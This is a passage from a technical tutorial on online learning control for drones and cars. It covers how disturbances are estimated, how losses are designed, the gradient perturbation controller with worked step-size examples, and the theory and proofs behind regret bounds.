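| Sensor reads 0.3 too high | y(t) | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The faulty sensor shifts the drone by 0.16 but barely appears in the disturbance log, and the moved target doesn't appear there at all. A controller that learns from logged disturbances will detect a gust or a weak command immediately, but it can detect the moved target only through the loss, and it may never detect the faulty sensor.

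The same condition can often go in more than one part of the problem, and researchers differ on where to put it. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) treats the curvature of the road as a disturbance to the car's heading error, and the friction between road and tyre as an unknown constant in the model. With a good map, the curvature is known in advance and could go into the planned path instead.

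### Calculating the disturbance afterwards

The controller calculates w(t) as the observed next state minus the predicted one, so its disturbance log also includes any error in the readings or the prediction.

*Reliable Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments* (Shi, 2023) describes how this worked for Neural-Lander, a 2019 controller for landing a 1.47 kg drone. The team calculated the unknown aerodynamic force as mass times measured acceleration, minus the weight and the thrust that the rotors should have produced. They got the acceleration by differentiating velocity numerically and the thrust formula from a bench test.

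Differentiating velocity to get acceleration amplifies noise. Suppose each velocity reading has an independent error of about 1 cm/s. At 100 readings a second, differencing consecutive readings produces an acceleration error of 1.4 m/s², equivalent to a false force of 2.1 N on this drone, a seventh of its weight. Differencing over a tenth of a second cuts the force error to 0.21 N but blurs any gust shorter than that. Neural-Lander used a higher-order differentiation formula and an indoor motion-capture system with 17 cameras. Outdoors, as Shi notes, the state has to come from an estimator such as a Kalman filter.

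The team used a single thrust coefficient, measured in the bench test at 2,000 revolutions per minute, although the true coefficient rises with rotor speed. The force that their neural network learned also rose with rotor speed, in line with the bench data, so part of the "air force" was probably an error in the thrust formula. This hardly matters for compensating the error in flight, but it would mislead anyone who read the log as a record of the air.

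In the small system, a sensor error e(t) adds e(t+1) − 0.9e(t) to the calculated disturbance. A constant offset mostly cancels, as in the table. A single satellite fix that is wrong by 1 produces a false gust of 1, followed by one of −0.9. Independent errors of variance s² add 1.81s² to the variance of the calculated disturbance.

A delay in applying commands produces false gusts in the log whenever the command changes. *CAPE* (2026), a simulation study of controllers for racing cars, delays steering commands by about 20 ms. At ten control steps a second, the old command would still be running for a fifth of each step. If the small system's command changes from 0 to −0.54, the logged disturbance is then about 0.11, even in still air.

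If the controller uses outdated matrices Â and B̂, the log contains w(t) + (A − Â)x(t) + (B − B̂)u(t) instead of w(t). In *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020) prove that this error is at most proportional to the model error, provided the model is already very accurate. With the previous section's constants for the small system, κ = 2 and γ = 0.1, the theorem requires A and B to be correct to about one part in a hundred million. But an error of 0.01 in B changes the log by only 0.0054 when the command is 0.54, so only the proportionality is useful in practice.

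They also prove a lemma that even a wrong model, when fed the calculated disturbances, reproduces the vehicle's actual states and commands exactly, because the disturbance is defined as whatever makes the model fit. If an engineer replays the controller's own log and gets a perfect match, the match is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

Even a correct log mixes disturbances that a controller should treat differently. Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances*, separate lasting conditions, such as a wind field or a payload, from short events, such as a gust strike or a motor fault. The learner receives only their sum, with no label. Smoothing this signal reduces the effect of short events but delays the response to lasting changes. A filter that moves a fifth of the way to each new value reduces a one-step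 spike of 1 to 0.2, but takes five steps to register about two thirds of a new steady wind.

Tan and Tzoumas use such a filter only for learning, so its lag does not affect the control loop. They also vary the learning rate. If a new error points in the same direction as the long-run average of past corrections, learning continues. If it agrees with neither the long-run nor the recent average, the controller ignores it. If it agrees only with the recent average, the controller treats the change in conditions as permanent. In four simulated flights, this gave a lower average tracking error than learning at a constant rate, and the improvement was largest under repeated impulses.

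### Disturbances that depend on the vehicle

Regret bounds usually hold even when disturbances react to the vehicle, as long as the disturbances stay below the assumed size limit W. Hazan and colleagues, whose controller has to learn the model, make the stricter assumption that the whole disturbance sequence is fixed before the trip. Agarwal and colleagues allow disturbances that react, but their bound grows with W², so doubling W makes the bound four times as large.

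Air drag can make W grow quickly because it increases roughly with the square of the speed of the air past the vehicle. If a 5 m/s wind pushes a hovering drone with a force F, the force is 4F when the drone flies into the wind at 5 m/s and zero when it flies with the wind at that speed. To cover all three cases, W has to allow for 4F, which makes the regret bound 16 times what it would be for hovering. However, drag opposes motion through the air. In Shi's data, the upward force on the drone increased as it descended and decreased as it climbed.

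Ground effect, the extra lift close to a surface, depends on height and multiplies the thrust. The standard steady-flow formula for a single rotor of diameter D at height z is

thrust near the ground = normal thrust / (1 − (D/8z)²).

The formula gives a thrust gain of 7% at half a rotor diameter above the ground and 33% at a quarter. At an eighth it gives infinite thrust, so it can't provide a finite W for a landing. Neural-Lander instead learned the force from flight data, with height, velocity, attitude and rotor speeds as inputs. Its controller landed the drone, whereas the baseline controller stopped 13 cm above the ground.

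Later work does this without collecting flight data beforehand. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) combines wind, a swinging payload and ground effect into one unknown function and updates it at every control step. In one test, a palm-sized drone flew a path partly 7 cm above a box and partly 72 cm above the floor. The average position error was 6.4 cm, compared with 14.4 cm without the updates. The function does not take height as an input, so the controller has to relearn the ground effect each time the drone crosses the edge of the box. That seems to work at this scale, but the logged disturbance will switch on and off depending on the drone's own route.

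Tyres are the worst case for a linear model. Sideways force grows with slip (the angle between where the wheel points and where it travels), then levels off and can fall. The model keeps predicting more force for more steering, so once the tyre has reached its limit, each extra degree of steering adds to the prediction error, which the controller logs as a disturbance.

*Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed limit with a relative one. It splits the disturbance into an outside part and a part caused by the model's errors, and requires the running total of the squared model errors to stay below h² times the running total of the squared state. The main algorithm tolerates h up to 1/(12√d) for d state variables, which is 0.083 for the small system. It targets the gain that cancels the old state, which is 0.9 here. A patch of ice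 that halves the effect of that command causes a disturbance of 0.45x, more than five times the limit. A short patch late in a long trip might still satisfy the condition, because the condition compares totals. The algorithm also needs as many independent commands as state variables, which rules out a car whose one steering angle controls both offset and heading.

### Why weak grip is not a push

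A push of limited size only moves the resting point. With a gain of 0.9, a steady push of size W holds the small system at W for as long as the push lasts.

The controller's gain K multiplies any error in B. *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) writes the uncertain part of the closed loop as a sum of terms B_j K x, where each B_j is a direction in which B may be wrong. Such a term can change whether errors shrink or grow.

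Suppose a controller has adapted to ice, where steering has 0.3 times its normal effect. The gain that cancels the old offset is then 0.9/0.3 = 3. When the car drives back onto dry asphalt, the next offset is 0.9x − 3x = −2.1x. An offset of 10 cm grows to 4 m in five steps, swinging from side to side. Relative to the ice model, the disturbance is −2.1x, which grows with the offset, so no W covers it.

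*Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) simulates a test track that could cause this. After a short dry stretch, the friction coefficient changes to 0.3, then 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. If steering effect were proportional to friction, a car that kept the gain of 3 would still be stable at 0.5, where each offset would be −0.6 times the last. At 0.7 the factor would be −1.2, and the oscillation would grow. The paper compares a controller that estimates friction online with controllers that assume a fixed value, such as 0.6 for a wet road or 0.3 for an icy one.

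Within limits, a controller can use the disturbance log to compensate for weak steering. Neural-Lander's learned force depends on the command, so the command appears on both sides of the control equation. Neural-Lander inserts the previous command on one side and proves that the procedure converges if the learned force changes less than the command does. On ice that halves steering, the disturbance is −0.5u, where u is the command, and repeated compensation raises an intended command v to 1.5v, then 1.75v, and towards 2v, the command needed on that ice. If the controller uses the model for 0.3 on a dry road, the condition fails and the commands diverge. If the tyre has already reached its limit, doubling the command has no effect.

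*Robust Online Convex Optimization for Disturbance Rejection* (2024) therefore models the two kinds of error separately. An unknown disturbance acts on the vehicle, and an unknown factor I + Δ multiplies the command, with an assumed limit on the size of Δ. If steering has half its expected effect, Δ = −0.5. The study assumes that Δ is constant, so Δ could represent a worn actuator but not a patch of ice. A separate section covers algorithms for models that change during a trip.

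### A loss for inspecting a bridge

A drone photographs a bridge from a planned line 3 m away. Let x be its drift from that line in metres, positive towards the bridge. The autopilot removes a tenth of the drift in each step of 0.2 s, u is the extra displacement that the learning controller orders for the step, and w is the displacement due to wind. This is the small system with units. A reasonable loss is

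c = (x / 0.2 m)² + r (u / 0.2 m)² + 10 (max(0, x − 0.5 m) / 0.2 m)².

A drift of 0.2 m adds one point to the loss, assuming that photographs taken further off course no longer overlap as planned. With r = 1, a command of 0.2 m in one step, or 1 m/s, also adds one point. The last term applies only on the bridge side, so a drift of 0.7 m adds 12.25 points away from the bridge and 22.25 towards it. This is still only a penalty, and a collision needs the different treatment described in the section on obstacles.

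Now let the gusts be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a root-mean-square size of 0.1 m per step. The table gives the average loss per step for three gains. The bridge-side term is negligible here.

| Gain | Typical drift | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.14 m | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 0.54 | 0.11 m | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 m | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.94 |

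Changing the weights in the loss can reverse the ranking of the benchmark policies. When Zhou and colleagues moved from simulation to real drones, they raised the weight on control effort from 0.01 to 0.1 to avoid aggressive flying, and left the weight on position at 2.5. A report that gives regret without the weights therefore omits information that readers need to compare the policies.

How much a weight matters depends on the weather. In a steady wind of 0.2 m per step towards the bridge, the gain of 0.82 is the best of the three at all three weights. Holding position against a steady wind takes a similar push with any of the gains, so changing the gain saves little effort.

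Instead of choosing r, Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, fix a tolerated tracking error and look for the weakest feedback that meets it. In their simplified model of a drone holding its altitude, the steady-state error is the unmodelled acceleration divided by the position gain. If the unmodelled acceleration is 1 m/s², keeping the error within 0.1 m requires a gain of 10 s⁻². If a learned model accounts for four fifths of that acceleration, a gain of 2 s⁻² is enough. A tolerance in centimetres is easier to discuss with a bridge inspector than a weight, but regret theorems don't apply to it directly because it isn't a loss.

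### A loss for a bend that may be icy

A car plans to take a bend of 50 m radius at 14 m/s. Let y be its distance outside the planned line, v its speed, and δ the steering angle beyond what the line requires. Charge

c = (y / 0.5 m)² + s ((14 m/s − v) / 2 m/s)² + (δ / 2°)²

at each step of 0.1 s, with s = 1 to begin with. The benchmark class has three policies, which enter the bend at 14, 12 or 10 m/s and hold that speed with δ = 0.

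To stay on the line, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/50. The tyres can supply at most the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s², and if that is not enough, the car slides outwards. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* gives typical coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet ones and 0.2 to 0.4 for ice. The table gives total losses over the first two seconds of the bend.

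| Speed | Dry, 0.8 | Ice, 0.3 | Ice, 0.2 | Ice, 0.3, with s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 0 | 69 | 277 | 69 |
| 12 m/s | 20 | 20 | 81 | 80 |
| 10 m/s | 80 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

With s = 1, the best speed in hindsight falls from 14 to 12 and then to 10 m/s as grip worsens, though 10 m/s is only narrowly the best. A sensible driver would slow down in the same way. With s = 4, the best policy on ice, where grip is 0.3, is to enter at 14 m/s and slide. After two seconds the car is 1.95 m outside its line, which puts it out of its lane on most roads, yet a controller that did the same would have zero regret.

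The regret calculation here is correct. The weight penalises being 2 m/s slow as much as being a metre off the line, and over twenty steps the slide has the lower total loss. An engineer could lower s or make the lane edge a hard constraint, which a later section covers. It would also be wise to compute the best policy in hindsight for a few bad days before trusting any loss, since the controller is meant to match that policy.

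The linear theory doesn't cover this example, because v² and the friction limit are both non-linear. Hazan and colleagues also define policy regret for non-linear vehicles, but their bound covers only linear ones.

### What never enters the loss

An unmeasured condition can still affect the loss if it changes something that the sensors measure. For example, wind that makes a drone drift increases the loss even if nothing detects the wind itself. A condition has no effect on the loss or on regret if it changes neither the measured state nor the command and has no term of its own in the loss.

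Sensor faults can hide a condition that the loss was meant to cover. Simchowitz and colleagues compute the loss from the sensor readings because the controller has no other information. Suppose a satellite positioning error puts the inspection drone 1 m closer to the bridge than its readings show. The readings show zero drift, so the computed loss is zero, but the bridge loss at the true position would be 87.5 points per step. The error doesn't show up in the regret either, because the replay scores every benchmark policy with the same faulty readings.

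Other conditions don't affect the regret because the loss has no term for them. The losses above are the same whether or not people are walking on the path below the bridge, and whether the car slides towards an oncoming lorry or an empty lane. In fog, the drone can hold its line to within a few centimetres and have regret close to zero even though none of its inspection photographs shows the concrete.

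## Running the learning controller, step by step

After choosing a model and a loss, an engineer can run a learning controller. The standard one is the algorithm Agarwal and colleagues published in 2019, which later papers call the gradient perturbation controller. It learns the weights of a disturbance-action policy by gradient descent while the vehicle moves.

### The control loop

Before the flight, the engineer supplies A, B, a gain K₀ that stabilises the vehicle and the planned number of steps T. For any vehicle that linear feedback can stabilise, semidefinite programming (a standard kind of convex optimisation) will find such a gain, according to *A Nonstochastic Control Approach to Optimization* (2023). The engineer also needs the strong-stability constants κ and γ and a limit κ_B on the size of B. These fix the memory length and the largest weights the controller may use:

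H = (1/γ) log(κ²T)

‖M_i‖ ≤ κ_B κ³ (1 − γ)^i for i = 1, …, H.

For the small system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with κ = 2 and γ = 0.1, a flight of 1,000 steps needs a memory of 83 steps. At ten steps a second, the controller responds to the last 8.3 seconds of wind. A flight ten times as long needs a memory of 106 steps. For a drone with twelve state variables and four inputs, each M_i has 48 entries, so a controller with a memory of 100 steps has 4,800 weights.

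At each step t, the controller does the following:

1. It measures x(t) and issues u(t) = −K₀x(t) + M₁w(t−1) + … + M_H w(t−H) with its current weights.
2. It measures x(t+1) and calculates w(t) = x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t).
3. It receives the loss function c_t and forms from it a surrogate loss g_t(M).
4. It moves the weights a short way downhill, from M to M − η∇g_t(M), where η is the step size.
5. If the new weights break the limits above, it replaces them with the nearest weights that don't. This is the projection.

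The surrogate loss g_t(M) is the loss the vehicle would have had at step t if it had been in state zero H steps earlier and had used the weights M ever since, in the logged wind. The controller calculates it from the log and the model. Starting the calculation H steps back keeps the work per step constant, whereas a replay from take-off would take longer as the flight went on.

The theorem's step size is proportional to 1/(GW²√T), where W is the limit on the size of the disturbances and G is the limit on the steepness of the losses. Agarwal and colleagues print W instead of W², but their own limit on the gradient grows with W², and *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* uses W² when it restates the result.

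### Why the controller learns weights and not a gain

Applying the model repeatedly over the last H steps gives the state as

x(t+1) = (A − BK₀)^(H+1) x(t−H) + Ψ₀w(t) + Ψ₁w(t−1) + … + Ψ_2H w(t−2H).

The matrix Ψ_i describes the effect of a disturbance i steps old. It is the sum of (A − BK₀)^i, included only when i ≤ H, and the terms (A − BK₀)^j B M_(i−j), for each j from 0 to H where M_(i−j) exists. Everything in these terms except the weights M is known, and no term multiplies one weight by another. The state and the command are therefore linear in the weights, which makes the surrogate loss convex.

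Gradient descent on a gain can get stuck. Suppose a gust has pushed the drone in the small system to 1, the air is now still, and the target has also moved to 1, so the loss is (x − 1)². Two steps later, a drone with gain k is at (0.9 − k)². Gains of 0 and 1.8 both put it at 0.81, with a loss of 0.036. The gain halfway between them, 0.9, puts it at 0, with a loss of 1. Gradient descent that started at 0.9 would stay there, because the loss has a local peak at that gain and its slope is zero. If the controller instead uses two disturbance weights and no feedback, the drone is at 0.81 + 0.9M₁ + M₂, and the loss has no peak where gradient descent could get stuck.

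### A run in steady wind

The policy has one weight and no extra feedback, u(t) = −M w(t−1). With the minus sign, M = 1 cancels a wind that repeats from one step to the next. The loss is x². A pilot has been holding the drone on target in a steady wind of 0.2 and now hands over to the learning controller, which starts at M = 0 with η = 0.05.

If M were held constant, the drone would settle at 2(1 − M), so the surrogate loss is 4(1 − M)², apart from a negligible effect of the finite memory. The slope of this loss is −8(1 − M), and each update adds 0.4(1 − M) to M.

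| Step | M | State | True loss | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.784 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The drift peaks at 0.35 on the next step and then fades. The total loss over the flight is 1.10. A drone with M = 1 from the start would have stayed on target, so the regret is also 1.10, however long the wind lasts.

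The surrogate loss is a poor estimate of the true loss here. At step 1 it is 4, because a drone that had always flown with M = 0 would be 2 units off target. The real drone has only just started to use that weight. The gap between the two losses closes as the weight settles, and the proof has to account for that gap.

Suppose the wind reverses after M has reached 1. A drone with M fixed at 1 jumps to −0.4 and loses 0.84 in total, as in the earlier comparison of three winds. The learning controller loses more, about 2.2 in total after the reversal, because the first surrogate loss after the reversal is (1.6 − 2M)², which is lowest at M = 0.8. With that weight, the drone would have been 0.4 downwind of its target when the wind turned, and the reversal would have carried it exactly onto the target. This would have been luck, but the gradient step still moves M towards 0.8. M falls to 0.83 over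 the next seven steps and returns to 1 about twenty steps after the reversal.

### Step sizes that are too small or too large

In the steady wind, each update multiplies the remaining error 1 − M by 1 − 8η. The next table shows the same run with other step sizes. The formula for the largest allowed weights limits M to the range from −7.2 to 7.2.

| Step size | M at steps 1 to 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
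| 0.005 | 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 | 37 in total |
| 0.05 | 0, 0.4, 0.64, 0.78 | 1.1 in total |
| 0.2 | 0, 1.6, 0.64, 1.22 | 0.1 in total |
| 0.3 | 0, 2.4, −0.96, 3.74 | about 4.6 per step, without end |

With a step size of 0.005, the controller learns the right weight but lets the drone drift more than a unit off target while learning. With 0.3, each update overshoots by more than the last until the projection stops M from growing further. M then jumps back and forth between 7.2 and −7.2, and the loss is 4.6 per step, compared with 4 for a drone that does nothing.

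The step size that looks best in the table, η = 0.2, would fail in a slightly stronger wind. In a steady wind of strength w, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 200w²η, so the updates diverge once w exceeds 0.1/√η. This limit is 0.22 for η = 0.2 and 0.45 for η = 0.05. In a wind of 0.6, the controller with η = 0.05 eventually has a loss of 41 per step, compared with 36 for a drone with no control. Doubling the wind strength requires a step size a quarter as large, which is why the theorem divides by W².

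Dividing by √T as well makes the steps smaller on long flights, where the controller would otherwise keep reacting to noise. If the gusts are independent and of size 0.2, the best weight is 0.9, with a loss of 0.04 per step. With η = 0.05, the weight keeps fluctuating around 0.9, which adds roughly 1% to the loss. The theorem has to cover much worse cases than this, so its step sizes are likely to be too small for ordinary weather.

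### What the theorem assumes

Under the assumptions below, the regret of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm against the best strongly stable linear gain is at most a constant times

G W² √T log T.

- The controller knows A and B exactly. The next section deals with models that are wrong.
- It measures the full state without error, so that it can calculate each disturbance.
- It has a strongly stable gain K₀ before the first step.
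- No disturbance is larger than W. Otherwise the disturbances can follow any pattern.
- The losses are convex. Wherever the state and the input are both smaller than some D, the slopes of the loss are at most GD. A quadratic loss meets this condition, because its slope grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum.

The limit W fits poorly with normally distributed gusts, which have no maximum size. The largest of 10,000 such gusts is typically about four times the root-mean-square size, so if W is set to cover every gust in the flight, W² is about fifteen times the mean square. *Online Control of Linear Systems under Unbounded Noise* (2024) analyses the same kind of policy without this limit.

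The algorithm also needs the whole function c_t after each step, because the surrogate loss depends on states that the vehicle never visited. An engineer who wrote the loss function already has it. If the controller receives only the value of the loss, the best regret rate that *Adaptive Online Non-stochastic Control* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites from earlier work is T^(3/4). The theorem also puts no limit on the commands. A motor that saturates at full thrust would break the linear model, and a later section covers such limits.

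### The proof in three parts

Let K* be the best strongly stable gain in hindsight. The proof bounds three differences and adds them up.

The first part shows that some disturbance-action policy does almost as well as K*. Under K*, the state is x(t) = w(t−1) + (A − BK*)w(t−2) + (A − BK*)²w(t−3) + …. The fixed feedback already supplies −K₀x(t), so the weights have to supply the missing (K₀ − K*)x(t). This gives

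M_i = (K₀ − K*)(A − BK*)^(i−1).

Agarwal and colleagues write the difference of the gains with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their definition of the policy. In the small system with K₀ = 0.54 and K* = 0.9, the formula gives M₁ = −0.36 and zero for all other weights, and the two policies match exactly. In general, the disturbance-action policy leaves out the terms older than H steps. Their size is proportional to (1 − γ)^H, and H is chosen to keep this factor below 1/(κ²T). The total error over T steps is therefore at most a constant times H, and H grows only like log T.

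The second part compares the true loss with a version that leaves out the state from H steps ago but keeps the weights the controller actually used at each step. The omitted state has been shrinking under K₀ since then, so the two losses differ by at most 2GD²κ³(1 − γ)^(H+1) per step, where D now bounds every state and input that can occur. These differences also add up to very little. In the small system without feedback, a memory of 83 steps leaves 0.014% of the old state.

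The third part is responsible for the √T. The loss at step t depends on the weights at the last H steps as well as the current ones, while the gradient step treats the weights as if they had never changed. Anava, Hazan and Mannor had analysed gradient descent for such losses with memory in 2015. Their bound on the regret is

R²/η + ηTG_f² + ηTLH²G_f.

Here R is the largest distance between two allowed sets of weights, G_f bounds the gradient of the surrogate loss, and L bounds how much the loss changes when the weights at one past step change. The first term is large if the steps are too short to reach good weights in time. The second is large if the steps are so long that they overshoot good weights.

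The third term accounts for the mismatch at step 1 of the run in steady wind. One update moves the weights by at most ηG_f, so the weights from j steps ago differ from the current ones by at most jηG_f. Summing this over j = 1, …, H gives the factor H². The sum of all three terms is smallest when η = R/√(G_f(G_f + LH²)T), and its value is then 2R√(G_f(G_f + LH²)T).

### What the hidden constants depend on

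The constant in the theorem is a polynomial in 1/γ, κ, κ_B and the number of state variables or inputs, whichever is larger. The third part of the proof alone contributes κ⁶, which is 64 for κ = 2. γ matters most. Xu gives its factor as γ^(−11/2), which is about 316,000 for γ = 0.1. Halving γ makes this factor about 45 times as large. Running the same controller at twice the frequency roughly halves γ, because errors then shrink less in each step.

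Xu's improved version of the algorithm reduces this factor to γ^(−5/2) when K₀ and the benchmark gains have the same γ. For γ = 0.1 that is about 316, a thousandth of the old factor, although the other constants differ too. The improved version mainly changes how the gradient step measures distance. Under strongly stable gains, the effect of a gust fades at a known rate, so the new distance gives more weight to changes in the response to older gusts.

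Xu also points out that the feedback K₀ in the 2019 algorithm both helps to represent the benchmark policies and steers the vehicle back after the weights change. A separate correction can do the steering instead. In the small system, suppose an update leaves the drone one unit away from where the new weights would have put it. Without feedback, this gap shrinks by a tenth per step, and the deviations add up to 10. A corrective gain of 0.9 removes the gap in one step, with a deviation of 1 in the state and 0.9 in the command. In Xu's analysis, the regret is at most the regret of choosing what to track plus the cost of all such corrections.

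### Why √T is the limit for general losses

If the losses are merely convex, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* gives a simple proof. The system has A = B = 0 and w = 1, so the state is always 1 whatever the controller does. The command u lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and a coin flip at each step decides whether the loss is 3/4 + u or 3/4 − u. A controller that chooses u before the flip has an expected loss of 3/4 per step. In hindsight, one sign will usually have come up more often, so the better of the two constant commands 1/2 and −1/2 has a lower average loss. The expected regret is at least √T/(2√3), or about 29 after 10,000 steps.

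Nothing in this example moves, so the limit comes from unpredictable changes in the losses, not from the difficulty of steering. An engineer may be able to do better if the loss function is fixed and known.

Other lower bounds show that slow decay increases regret. Xu uses the system x(t+1) = u(t) + W with only two benchmark policies. One issues no command, so the state stays at W, and the other feeds back most of the state, which drifts to W/γ. Because these states are far apart, choosing the wrong policy adds a lot of regret, and any algorithm has regret of at least order W√T/γ.

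*Optimal Regret for Online Storage Control via Cumulative Policies* (Asgari and Neely, 2026) studies a store that keeps a fraction α of its contents from one step to the next, such as a leaky battery charged by a solar panel. The store follows the same equation as the small system, but with a one-sided command, since the controller can withdraw from the store but never refill it. With τ = 1/(1 − α), the lowest possible regret is of order τ^(3/2)√T once T exceeds τ. The factor τ^(3/2) is about 32 for α = 0.9 and 1,000 for α = 0.99. It is higher than the 1/γ in Xu's example, probably because a controller that has withdrawn too much can only wait for the store to refill.

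### Faster rates for curved losses

A loss is *strongly convex* if it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, as x² + u² does. In the guessing game from the first section, the squared error has this property and the regret grows only like log T. Researchers expected something similar in control, but proving it took several steps.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online Control* (2019) proved a bound of order log⁷T for strongly convex losses and random disturbances. Ignoring constants, log⁷T falls below √T only after about 3 × 10²⁴ steps, so the bound is a proof of principle and is no use for any real flight. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) then obtained a log T bound for arbitrary disturbances, provided the loss is a known quadratic function. This result applies to the bridge inspection in the previous section if the engineer leaves out the extra penalty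 on the bridge side.

Losses that change from step to step are harder to handle, because a loss that curves in x and u need not curve in the weights. In still air, the weights have no effect. In a steady wind of 0.2, a policy with two weights, u(t) = −M₁w(t−1) − M₂w(t−2), has the surrogate loss 4(1 − M₁ − M₂)². This loss is flat along the line M₁ + M₂ = 1, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is equally good.

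Simchowitz (2020), in *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic*, proved that the usual analysis, which penalizes the total distance the weights move, can't give a rate better than T^(1/3) for losses of this kind. Simchowitz's algorithm measures movement differently, taking shorter and shorter steps in directions that past disturbances have tested, such as M₁ + M₂ in the steady wind, and keeping longer steps for untested ones. Movement along the trough doesn't increase the loss as long as the wind stays steady. The regret is then bounded by a power of log T, for arbitrary disturbances and changing strongly convex losses. *Adaptive Gradient Online Control* covers the cases in between, with rates that improve from √T towards log T as the losses become more curved.

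The regret bounds of all these efficient algorithms still get worse as γ shrinks. For strongly convex losses, Xu proves a bound that grows like log T times the number of entries in the gain matrix and depends on γ only through the steepness of the losses. The method follows a weighted average of the trajectories of a very large number of gains. For a drone with 48 entries in its gain matrix, even ten values per entry would mean 10⁴⁸ gains, so nobody could run it. Nobody has yet shown whether a practical algorithm can match Xu's bound. Strong convexity doesn't help against the wider class of policies with no fixed rate of forgetting, where Xu's lower bound of order √(T log T) still applies.

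### Acting on sensor readings

When the sensors don't measure the full state, the controller of Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan, from the previous section, applies its weights to the readings the sensors would have given without any commands. In the small system, the steady wind of 0.2 would push an uncontrolled drone to 2. A weight of −0.1 on that reading gives a command of −0.2, which cancels the wind.

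Simchowitz's faster algorithm uses the same policies, and its bound also holds under partial observation and arbitrary sensor errors. But the loss is still computed from the sensor readings. If the sensor reads 0.3 too high, the same weight makes the drone settle at −0.3, where the reading and the gradient are both zero, so the controller stops updating.

### Adapting to easy weather and using forecasts

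The step size of the 2019 algorithm depends on the worst wind the engineer allows for, even on a calm day. The adaptive controller of Mhaisen and Iosifidis sets its step size from the gradients that occur. At each step, it chooses the weights that minimise the sum of all surrogate losses so far plus a penalty for moving away from earlier weights. The larger the gradients, the faster the penalty grows. The regret bound is proportional to the square root of the summed gradient sizes (or their squares, where those are larger), so it is low on a calm day and still of order √T on the worst one.

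They tested it on a system equivalent to two side-by-side copies of the small system, with A = 0.9 and B = 1 in each direction, ten disturbance weights and linear losses. When the wind and the slopes of the loss were both a tenth of their assumed maximum, its average regret was roughly a tenth of the 2019 algorithm's. With a constant wind and constant losses at the maximum, its average regret was up to 3.9 times higher. When the losses changed sign every 1,000 steps, the two controllers performed about equally. It therefore seems a good choice for a vehicle that rarely meets the maximum wind it was designed for.

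Forecasts can reduce the regret further. *Optimistic Online Non-stochastic Control via FTRL* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2024) gives the controller predictions of the next few loss functions and lets it revise them at every step. A survey drone, for instance, can use its flight plan to predict roughly when its target will move. The controller measures how wrong the earlier predictions were and sets its weights more cautiously the larger the errors. With perfect predictions, the regret stays below a constant however long the flight is, and with useless ones it is still of order √T. The predictions need to cover only about the next log T steps.

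Both analyses assume that errors fade without feedback. A quadrotor tips over without feedback, so its ordinary autopilot would have to be included in A for either result to apply. The most recent work on prediction is *Predictive Online Disturbance-Action Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026).

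## When the vehicle model is wrong or changes

The algorithm in the previous section needs the exact matrices A and B, which engineers rarely have. When a drone picks up a parcel, a propeller chips or a road freezes, the controller calculates disturbances from a model that no longer matches the real dynamics. Sublinear regret is still possible in many such cases, but only with time spent on experiments, a slower rate, or assumptions that are hard to check.

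### Probing a vehicle that is unknown but fixed

If A and B are constant but unknown, they can be estimated by least squares, which finds the matrices that best predict each recorded state from the one before. This works when the disturbances are independent with mean zero, but it can fail in a steady wind. For example, if the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t) receives no commands in a wind of 0.2, its state settles at 2. Each state then equals the one before, so least squares gives A = 1 instead of 0.9. Random commands of +1 and −1 lower the estimate to 0.943, but a longer flight doesn't bring it any closer to 0.9. Adding a constant to the fit would fix this case, but not every other pattern of wind.

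Hazan and colleagues use random commands differently. For the first T₀ steps, the controller issues u(t) = −Kx(t) + η(t), where K is a gain already known to stabilise the vehicle and a coin flip sets each entry of η(t) to +1 or −1. The controller then averages the products of η(t) with the states that follow. The coin flips are independent of the wind, so the wind's contribution averages out to zero whatever its pattern. In the small system with K = 0, the average of x(t+1)η(t) tends to B = 1 and the average of x(t+2)η(t) tends to AB = 0.9, which together give A. After the first T₀ steps, the controller treats its estimates as exact and runs the algorithm for known models.

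A longer experiment reduces the model error, but its random commands add loss at each of the T₀ steps. The remaining error shrinks like 1/√T₀ and adds a proportional loss at every later step. The total is of order T₀ + T/√T₀, which is lowest when T₀ is of order T^(2/3). The regret therefore grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for a known model. Ignoring constants, the regret after 10,000 steps is 464 instead of 100. At ten steps a second, the controller would issue random commands for the first 46 seconds of a 17-minute flight.

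The constants are far worse. If the error after T₀ random commands is 1/√T₀, the small system needs 10¹⁶ commands, or some 30 million years, to reach the accuracy of one part in a hundred million that the proof requires. The theorem is useful for understanding how the regret grows, but not for deciding how long to experiment.

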